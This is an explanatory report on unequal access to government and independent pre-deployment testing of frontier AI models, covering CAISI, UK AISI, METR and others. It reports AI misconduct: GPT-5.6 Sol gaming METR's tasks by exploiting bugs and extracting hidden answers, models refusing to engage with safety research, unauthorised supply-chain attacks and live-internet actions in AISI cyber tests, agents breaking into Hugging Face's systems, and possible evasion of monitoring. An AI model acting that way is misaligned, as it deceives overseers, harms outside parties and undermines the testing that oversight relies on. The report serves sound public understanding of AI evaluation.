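# Unequal access to government and independent testing of AI models

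## What do outside testers do, and what does "two-tier access" mean?

External testing is the examination of an AI model by people who do not work for its developer, the company that trained it. It is called pre-deployment testing when it happens before the public can use the model. In the United States and Britain, developers take part voluntarily, usually under a testing agreement that gives a tester access to their models, often before release.

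Some outside testers are government institutes. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It signed its current agreements with developers as CAISI.

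The other testers are independent evaluators, non-governmental bodies that test models they did not build. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit, studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced systems. Others specialise in biology or deceptive behaviour, and some are commercial firms.

### What the testers look for

Many external tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. To test cyberattack capabilities, AISI builds simulated computer networks and has the model attack them. One simulation, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.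 Only Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed the simulation before. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real, well-guarded network would be harder to break into.

Biology tests are more like exams. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave an unreleased OpenAI model questions about the methods used in molecular biology labs. The model scored 56.2%, higher than every human specialist who had taken the test. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored higher still on the questions it answered, but it refused more than half of the test. Refusals make a score hard to interpret, because the tester cannot tell whether the model could have answered the questions it refused. Testers therefore ask for a safeguards-off version, a copy of the model whose refusals and filters the developer has reduced or removed.

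Other tests look at how a model tends to behave when nobody has asked it to do harm. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, but two of the models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with the safety work. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks reach a victim through software the victim relies on.

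### Developers, contractors and independent bodies

Developers run such tests themselves, and publish many of the results in a "system card" that accompanies the model. OpenAI's card for its GPT-5.6 family rates all three models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. The scale comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding how much protection a model needs. The developer knows the model best, but it also writes the scale, does the measuring and has a product to release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can put pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early.

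A paid contractor brings outside skill, but its income depends on the company whose model it is judging. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose such financial ties, and they call for payment models that would reduce this dependence.

METR, an independent tester, lives mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large quantities of free tokens (units of model usage) that the companies supply. It also needs their goodwill. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an exercise with four large developers, the staff wrote that maintaining good working relationships had affected the design of the process and some of their judgment calls. A tester's independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends at least as much on who controls what the tester may publish as on who pays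 it.

### One test from start to finish

METR's examination of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of that OpenAI family, is unusually well documented. METR (2026) published its summary on 26 June.

METR first signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, under which OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the eventual post. METR then got access to the finished model and to a version without safeguards, which OpenAI calls "railfree". METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before its answer. OpenAI provided a setup guide for Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

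METR (2026) describes how it keeps unreleased models secret during testing. Staff give each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even in conversations where everybody knows which model they mean. Only the researchers on the evaluation may generate or read the model's output.

METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in order to estimate its time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated, in METR's sense of exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same setup, and the estimate came to depend almost entirely on what to do about it:

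| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (the standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. An outside test can therefore depend partly on the developer's own numbers.

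OpenAI then reviewed what METR had written. They had informally agreed that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not interfere with the conclusions, and METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told its readers so.

Apollo Research, another outside group with early access, found that the model voiced awareness of being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

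Many tests are never publicly summarized. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

### Testing and auditing

People often call this work auditing, a term METR has objected to. After its first trials, on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything. It described the trials as informal pilots or research collaborations. They took place under non-disclosure agreements, METR had no duty or right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect a release. The GPT-4 testers did not have the final version of the model. In its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR similarly warned that the public should not take the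 evaluation for "robust formal oversight or accountability".

A test measures what a model can do or how it behaves. An audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor therefore needs a standard to judge against and information about the company beyond the model, while a tester can often do without both.

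Some recent work falls between the two. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its systems pose limited danger, and METR has reviewed several of them and was free to disagree. METR (2026) wrote of the February 2026 report's section on the automation of AI research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected, among other things, to the sample size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence.

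### Depth of access

Depth of access is how much the tester gets to see and use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to work as separate. A developer can give a tester plenty of one but little of another.

The lowest level of access is the same as the public's. METR tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025 with no company involvement, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek has published its parameters and anyone can run it without asking. A tester with only public access to a closed model has to use the public interface, with the same filters and usage limits as every customer. The filters can hide the model's capabilities, and the limits may allow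 too few runs for a statistically sound result.

A safeguards-off version removes the first problem. In one UK AISI exercise, agents had to break through three connected simulated networks and retrieve a final flag. OpenAI says AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse, to measure what the model could do without them. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took the other two. Such incidents give developers some reason to be selective about who runs these tests.

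A tester with a safeguards-off copy of a model still sees only its inputs and outputs. With access to the model's internals, a tester can also read its activations, the numbers passing through its layers, and can for example look for a pattern that occurs when the model is lying, whatever its answer says. Charnock and colleagues found that external evaluators often do not get this access, which could also help someone reconstruct a commercially valuable design.

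Access to company documents and staff lets testers learn about more than the model itself. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, the company shared unredacted internal material, answered written questions and let the reviewers interview key employees, according to METR. For the February 2026 report, Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

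In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the terms still exclude customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Employee-level access therefore does not include everything in the white-box category. The same developer can also offer very different terms to different testers. Anthropic cannot veto what the METR team publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, while SecureBio, which does more limited reviews for the company, needs its approval before publishing.

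### Why timing matters

Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to fix problems before the public uses it. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment work by AISI and CAISI that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. If testers find the same problem a month after launch, the developer can still patch the model, but the public has been using the faulty version in the meantime.

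Testers often get little time. The EU's Code of Practice, which providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show compliance with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time a tester can run existing tests and catch obvious weaknesses, but can rarely design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access may delay the launch, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so that the tested version no longer matches the released one.

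In a January 2025 post, METR argued that pre-deployment testing is an inadequate framework for managing risk because a model can be dangerous before its public release. Developers use new models internally first, and a test timed to the launch misses that period.

### The claim of two-tier access

"Two-tier access" is the charge that a handful of large developers enjoy government and independent testing while everyone else goes without. The tiers are tiers of developers, and the charge combines three propositions that can be true or false separately:

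1. External testing is concentrated on a few developers.
2. The concentration benefits those developers.
3. Other developers cannot get an equivalent.

Counting the developers that have government agreements, and those whose models METR and its peers have examined, largely shows how concentrated testing is. The count should separate tests done in partnership with the developer from tests done without its help, and compare the tested companies with the untested ones. Testers may simply be focusing on the greatest risks if the few tested companies build nearly all of the most dangerous models, but that explanation is weaker if untested companies build equally capable models.

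Whether developers benefit from testing is harder to establish, because there are more plausible arguments than actual cases. Brundage and colleagues expect developers that pass rigorous audits to gain an edge in procurement, particularly with governments and regulated industries. PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks could soon treat a government check as a seal of inspection. Both are predictions, and stronger evidence would be a buyer that chose a model because of its testing, or a law or contract that treats tested developers differently. Testing also takes staff time, can delay launches, creates a risk of leaks and occasionally leads to a public rebuke. Brundage and colleagues warn that when only some companies submit to auditing, the responsible ones may be at a disadvantage.

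Access to equivalent testing matters most to smaller developers, meaning companies that train their own general-purpose models but have far less revenue and computing power than OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. In February 2025, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* promised voluntary testing to "model builders of all sizes", who could then share the results with government institutes if they wished. Judging whether access is equal in practice would require knowing whether smaller companies have taken up such offers, at what price, and whether testers have turned any away. A tester could refuse a company because it lacks staff, not because it favours others. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Tests for smaller developers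 are equivalent only if they are as thorough as those larger companies get, happen as early and leave the tester as free to publish.

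## Which developers have testing agreements with governments?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with CAISI. Britain's AISI has arrangements with all of these except xAI. Neither institute appears to have announced an agreement to test a smaller developer's models before release. The closest is a 2025 memorandum between the British government and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, but it contains no commitment to testing.

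### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements let the institute examine major new models before and after their release. The institute and AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, both before release, and published their results that same year.

Under the Trump administration, CAISI kept these agreements but renegotiated them to match instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the plan, published in July 2025, CAISI leads the government's national security assessments of AI models, according to Tom's Hardware.

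Most public information about the terms comes from CAISI's May announcement. CAISI may evaluate a model before and after its public release and do other research with the developer. Developers "frequently" provide versions with safeguards turned off, which suggests that this is common but not required. Staff from other parts of the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a CAISI-convened group of national security specialists from several agencies.

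The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which a government institute can offer and most independent evaluators can't. To find out whether a model would help somebody build a weapon, a tester may need to compare its answers with secret information.

CAISI wants the tests to inform the government about AI capabilities and international competition, and to lead to voluntary product improvements. It did not announce a minimum testing period, a requirement to submit every model, or a power to delay releases. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that neither AI companies nor other parts of the federal government are legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

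CAISI reported more than 40 completed evaluations, but did not break them down by company or say how many took place before release. OpenAI and Anthropic may account for many of them because they had a head start of almost two years, but that is a guess.

Later in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements and, according to Transformer, gave no explanation. The removal doesn't seem to have ended the agreements. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* still listed all five companies as working with CAISI after the centre's director resigned that summer. But outsiders now have less official information about the agreements, and since June the administration has also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

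### The large companies without an agreement

Meta was not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware described them as every major American frontier lab, meaning every major developer of the most advanced models. On 23 June the New York Times reported that the administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review, and that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to share its models. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* relayed the story. Meta told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon.

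Neither Meta nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a signature since then. Financial Express left both Meta and Amazon, which also trains its own models, off its list, but a newspaper's list is weak evidence that no agreement exists.

So being a very large company does not guarantee an agreement. But Meta's case differs from that of a small company that can't find a tester, because the government was asking Meta to take part and Meta had not yet said yes.

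Meta's chief executive did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page commitment, on 29 September 2026, alongside the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the accord, each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator check whether its internal safety controls work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories later told the administration that they would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

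A company can meet this part of the accord by hiring a private auditor, without showing the government an unreleased model, so it is not a testing agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, while Nvidia signed the accord but is not among the five developers with CAISI agreements.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created another way for developers to give the government access to their models. He had called off an earlier signing, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

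The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns "covered frontier models", which are defined by their skill at cyberattack and cyberdefence. Government agencies must develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then decides how capable a model must be to count as covered, after consulting other officials. A model that was dangerous only because of its biological capabilities would not qualify, although CAISI could still examine it under a testing agreement.

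The order told officials to design a voluntary framework with developers that would work roughly like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

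The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Press accounts often say only "30 days before release." The government could therefore see a model earlier than those accounts suggest, when the developer still has more time to change it.

Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the protection of intellectual property. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or a requirement for government clearance, so a developer that does not participate can still release its model.

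### Can a smaller developer take part?

Nothing in the order excludes small companies. It sets no minimum revenue, computing budget or number of users. The threshold depends on what the model can do, so a small company whose model was exceptionally good at finding software flaws could qualify even if a much larger company with a weaker model did not. On paper, the order appears to target the riskiest models rather than favor the biggest firms.

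A smaller developer can't run the benchmarks itself to see whether its model is close to the threshold, because they are classified. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies. The order also creates no right enforceable against the government, so a small company couldn't use it to force officials to act if they were slow to answer or had no staff available to test its model.

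There may be further conditions that outsiders haven't seen. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, and that an official said talks on the next steps were under way. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

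The White House's testing framework was still confidential on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and that the process had been "productive". OpenAI is the only confirmed participant in CBS News' account. Other developers, possibly including small ones, may have taken part without disclosing it.

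It is also unclear how the framework fits with CAISI's agreements. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of designing the framework. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role, and the May draft did not include even that, according to BGR. But Reuters reported in October that CAISI plays a part in the administration's testing of models before deployment. A company with a CAISI agreement already has contacts in the government, but it is unknown whether it gets through the new process faster.

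### CAISI's names and its place in government

When the administration dropped the name "AI Safety Institute", Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation imposed under the guise of national security. Tom's Hardware found that the core work stayed much the same. The name later changed to CAISSI, probably because Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

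The centre's leadership has been less stable than its work. In April 2026 the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned about three months after his appointment. Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent office, has been acting director since.

Control has also been moving towards the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that Lutnick had invited two White House officials six months earlier to help manage the centre, and that three of the centre's senior staff would now move to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

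Congress has never given CAISI a permanent legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's current role into law, according to Transformer. Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can change who runs the testing and what the centre may publish. It could also renegotiate the agreements a second time.

### Britain's arrangements

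AISI has no direct regulatory powers. The British government has signed broad memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, before any of these memoranda were signed.

Tests of particular models are better evidence. AISI examined a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and Google gave it early access to Gemini 3. Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI but none from CAISI. Transformer suspects that AISI is better at finding them, but some of CAISI's findings could be classified or simply left out of the cards. Microsoft's arrangement with AISI has produced much less public evidence.

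The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (16 June 2025), by contrast, is mainly about using Cohere's products in public services, attracting AI researchers to Britain and cooperating on defence. A short passage on security covers joint work on science, best practices and standards. This "may include" exploring research collaborations with AISI on model capabilities and risks, on safeguards and on society's resilience.

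Cohere made a firmer promise elsewhere in the same document, to give its latest models to researchers on two government fellowship programmes for work on scientific and social problems. The document contains no matching promise to let AISI test those models before release.

The memorandum's wording has limited significance because, like those with larger companies, it is voluntary and has no legal force. AISI could test a Cohere model at any time if both sides agreed. The main difference is that there are public records of AISI testing OpenAI and Anthropic models, but apparently none of a comparable test of a Cohere model.

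### Who backed testing at Bletchley?

More companies were willing at first. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and companies backed a plan for governments to help test advanced models before and after release. Nine companies supported it, counting Google and Google DeepMind as one: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The plan was not legally binding and did not require any company to hand over a particular model.

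Five of the nine now have agreements with CAISI. The other four, Amazon, Meta, Inflection and Mistral, have little in common. Amazon and Meta are among the richest companies in the world. Inflection was a well-funded start-up, but it turned to business customers after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Governments then had much less reason to test its models.

Mistral, a French company that still trains general-purpose models, backed government testing at the same time as OpenAI and Anthropic, but no agreement with CAISI or AISI seems to have followed. It is unclear whether Mistral lost interest, the institutes had other priorities, or nobody pursued the matter. Many of Mistral's models are open-weight, but open weights don't help anyone test a model before its release.

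### The American request to withhold models from Britain

In autumn 2026 the larger companies' access to AISI turned out to depend on the US government too. The Trump administration asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with AISI before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) carried Reuters' account of the Telegraph report and noted that the companies and Trump's representatives had not immediately responded to questions.

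The request was not a law, but a developer that ignored it would have risked a quarrel with its own government. It is unclear whether any company withheld a model because of it. The request came even though, according to Transformer, CAISI and AISI had a memorandum on sharing research and model testing at the time.

For a few weeks, the companies with the best access to outside testing faced a restriction because they were American and advanced. The request concerned US developers, so Cohere and Mistral could presumably have shown AISI whatever they liked.

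### Other governments

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, does not depend on testing agreements because the Act gives it legal power to evaluate models and request access to them from their providers. This power applies to European companies such as Mistral as well as American ones.

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and Australia have also set up AI safety institutes, but there is far less public evidence that they test unreleased models. Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation on evaluation with the Japanese institute in October 2025, which is a looser commitment than handing over each new model. Several countries' institutes ran their first joint testing exercise in November 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1, which was already public.

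### The American and British record

The table covers CAISI and AISI. "None known" means there is no public record of an agreement or test, though a private one may exist.

| Developer | Institute | Date | Is pre-deployment testing documented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes, including o1 |
| Anthropic | CAISI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Yes, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
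| Google DeepMind | CAISI | 5 May 2026 | The agreement provides for it; CAISI's announcement named no model |
| Microsoft | CAISI | 5 May 2026 | The agreement provides for it; CAISI's announcement named no model |
| xAI | CAISI | 5 May 2026 | The agreement provides for it; CAISI's announcement named no model |
| Meta | CAISI | Hoped to sign in June 2026; no signature known | None known |
| OpenAI | AISI | Memorandum of July 2025; testing since 2024 | Yes, including o1 |
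| Anthropic | AISI | Memorandum of February 2025; testing since 2024 | Yes, including Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Google DeepMind | AISI | Memorandum of December 2025 | Yes, early access to Gemini 3 |
| Microsoft | AISI | Backed testing in November 2023; date of arrangement unclear | None known |
| Cohere | AISI | Memorandum of 16 June 2025 | None known; research collaboration "may" follow |
| Amazon | None known | Backed testing in November 2023 | None known |
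| Mistral | None known | Backed testing in November 2023 | None known |
| Inflection | None known | Backed testing in November 2023 | None known |

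## Which developers do METR and other independent evaluators test?

METR works most closely with OpenAI and Anthropic. All the reports on specific models that it has published in partnership with a company cover models from those two. Google, Meta and Amazon have cooperated with METR in more limited ways, and METR has tested several Chinese models without their developers' help. Less is publicly known about the work of Apollo Research, SecureBio and other evaluators, but their known clients are mostly the same large companies.

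### METR's reports on individual models

METR lists its model evaluation reports on its website and labels each one "Partnership" or "No company involvement". The copy of 23 November 2026 has 15 entries:

| Date of report | Model | Developer | METR's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Partnership |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Partnership |
| 19 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | Partnership |
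| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Partnership |
| 27 June 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen models | DeepSeek, Alibaba | No company involvement |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | OpenAI | Partnership |
| 4 April 2025 | Claude 3.7 | Anthropic | Partnership |
| 5 March 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No company involvement |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | Partnership |
| 12 February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | No company involvement |
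| 31 January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Partnership |
| 30 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | Anthropic | Partnership |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | Partnership |
| 7 August 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Partnership |
| 17 March 2023 | GPT-4 and Claude | OpenAI, Anthropic | Partnership |

Twelve of the 15 entries are partnerships. Nine of these cover OpenAI models and five cover Anthropic models, including two that cover both. No model from Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Mistral or Cohere has an entry.

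The three reports without company involvement all date from the first half of 2025. Many models from DeepSeek and from Alibaba, the Chinese internet group behind Qwen, are open-weight, so METR didn't need the companies' permission. Alibaba is very large, so size alone doesn't explain which companies are METR's partners.

A partnership with an evaluator does not always mean a model is tested before release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and METR published its report in August. Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and METR published its report at the end of October. METR may have started work on either model before its launch, but these dates alone don't show whether it did.

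The evidence that METR had access before release is better for recent models. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its work on GPT-5 as a pre-deployment evaluation, and METR has used the same description for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Its reports on GPT-4.5 and on o3 and o4-mini came out on the days OpenAI released those models, so METR must have had access beforehand.

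The label also covers different amounts of help from developers. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to establish whether METR's measurements could be misleading. An evaluator with access only to the model would not have had these answers, which METR said increased its confidence in the results.

### Tests missing from the list

METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) also reported capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. None of the four has its own entry. In the progress report, METR directed readers to an online dashboard for the results and did not say whether Moonshot had helped.

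Some testing may never become public. METR sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer has given METR an unreleased model. METR could therefore have tested a smaller developer's model privately. There is no evidence that it has, but the lack of a published report does not rule it out.

The list also understates METR's activity in 2026. It has nine entries from 2025 and only two from 2026, because METR has put more of its effort into assessing whole companies. In late 2025, METR said it would periodically assess each company's risk of losing control of its AI systems instead of focusing on a single model.

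An October 2026 copy of METR's *Featured Research* page lists seven more partnership reports of this broader kind. Four cover only Anthropic and two cover only OpenAI. Only the Frontier Risk Report involves any other company.

### Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI

METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The best-documented pilot, for the Frontier Risk Report, ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. For that pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them.

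METR has examined models from Google and Meta, even though neither company appears in the table. METR's access was arguably deeper than in an ordinary pre-deployment test, because it included models the companies were using internally and might not release for some time.

METR followed the same process with all four companies. It wrote a private report for each one, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. No company had the right to approve the public report, but all four received a draft a week before publication. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

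Companies could also leave the pilot without a public announcement at any point before they approved the use of their information. The four named companies are therefore those that stayed to the end, and outsiders can't know whether any others started. Outsiders also can't use the report to rank the four, because METR tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons of their safety or capabilities.

Amazon was not among the four. METR names it as a partner in earlier pilots but has no Amazon model on its list, so it is hard to tell how much Amazon shared. xAI has given METR access and free tokens. METR uses such tokens for research and engineering as well as testing, so the donation doesn't show that METR has evaluated xAI's models. METR does not list Microsoft as a partner.

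### Reviews of risk reports

METR appears to have reviewed Anthropic's risk reports more regularly than any other developer's. It has done so five times since October 2025, counting separately two reviews of different sections of the August 2026 report. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage.

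According to METR (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted report for the review of Claude Opus 4.6, as it had done in 2025. METR assessed the redactions as well as the report's argument, which gives readers some protection against a company removing inconvenient evidence by calling it confidential.

METR did a similar review for OpenAI in 2025, looking at the methods OpenAI was using to assess the dangers of gpt-oss. METR later published its recommendations and OpenAI's response. It has not published reviews of this kind for Google, Meta, Amazon or xAI. This may be partly because METR can only review a detailed risk report if a company writes one and shares it.

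### Assessments inside the companies

Evaluators who test a model through an interface learn little about how its developer monitors it. In its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that future models might learn to evade a company's monitoring, and said that checking for this would require deep access to internal systems.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines an "embedded assessment" as one that gives independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly hosted such assessments.

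Anthropic hosted the first of these collaborations in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration, according to METR.

Over the summer, OpenAI twice hosted METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. On one visit, they investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators spent six days at OpenAI but, according to Charnock and colleagues, could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

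The other review ran from 21 July to 11 August and examined OpenAI's monitoring system. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and both researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and they worked on company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

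Anthropic then invited METR to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR received data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Even then, METR knew the unreleased models by codenames that differed from the ones Anthropic used internally, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

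Anthropic restricted what METR could publish much more than what it could access. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had complete independence to form its conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

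McCandlish also said this study was separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators, which gave six METR researchers employee-level access in October. If Anthropic asks for a redaction under that programme, METR can publicly describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR and Redwood did not have that freedom at OpenAI in the summer.

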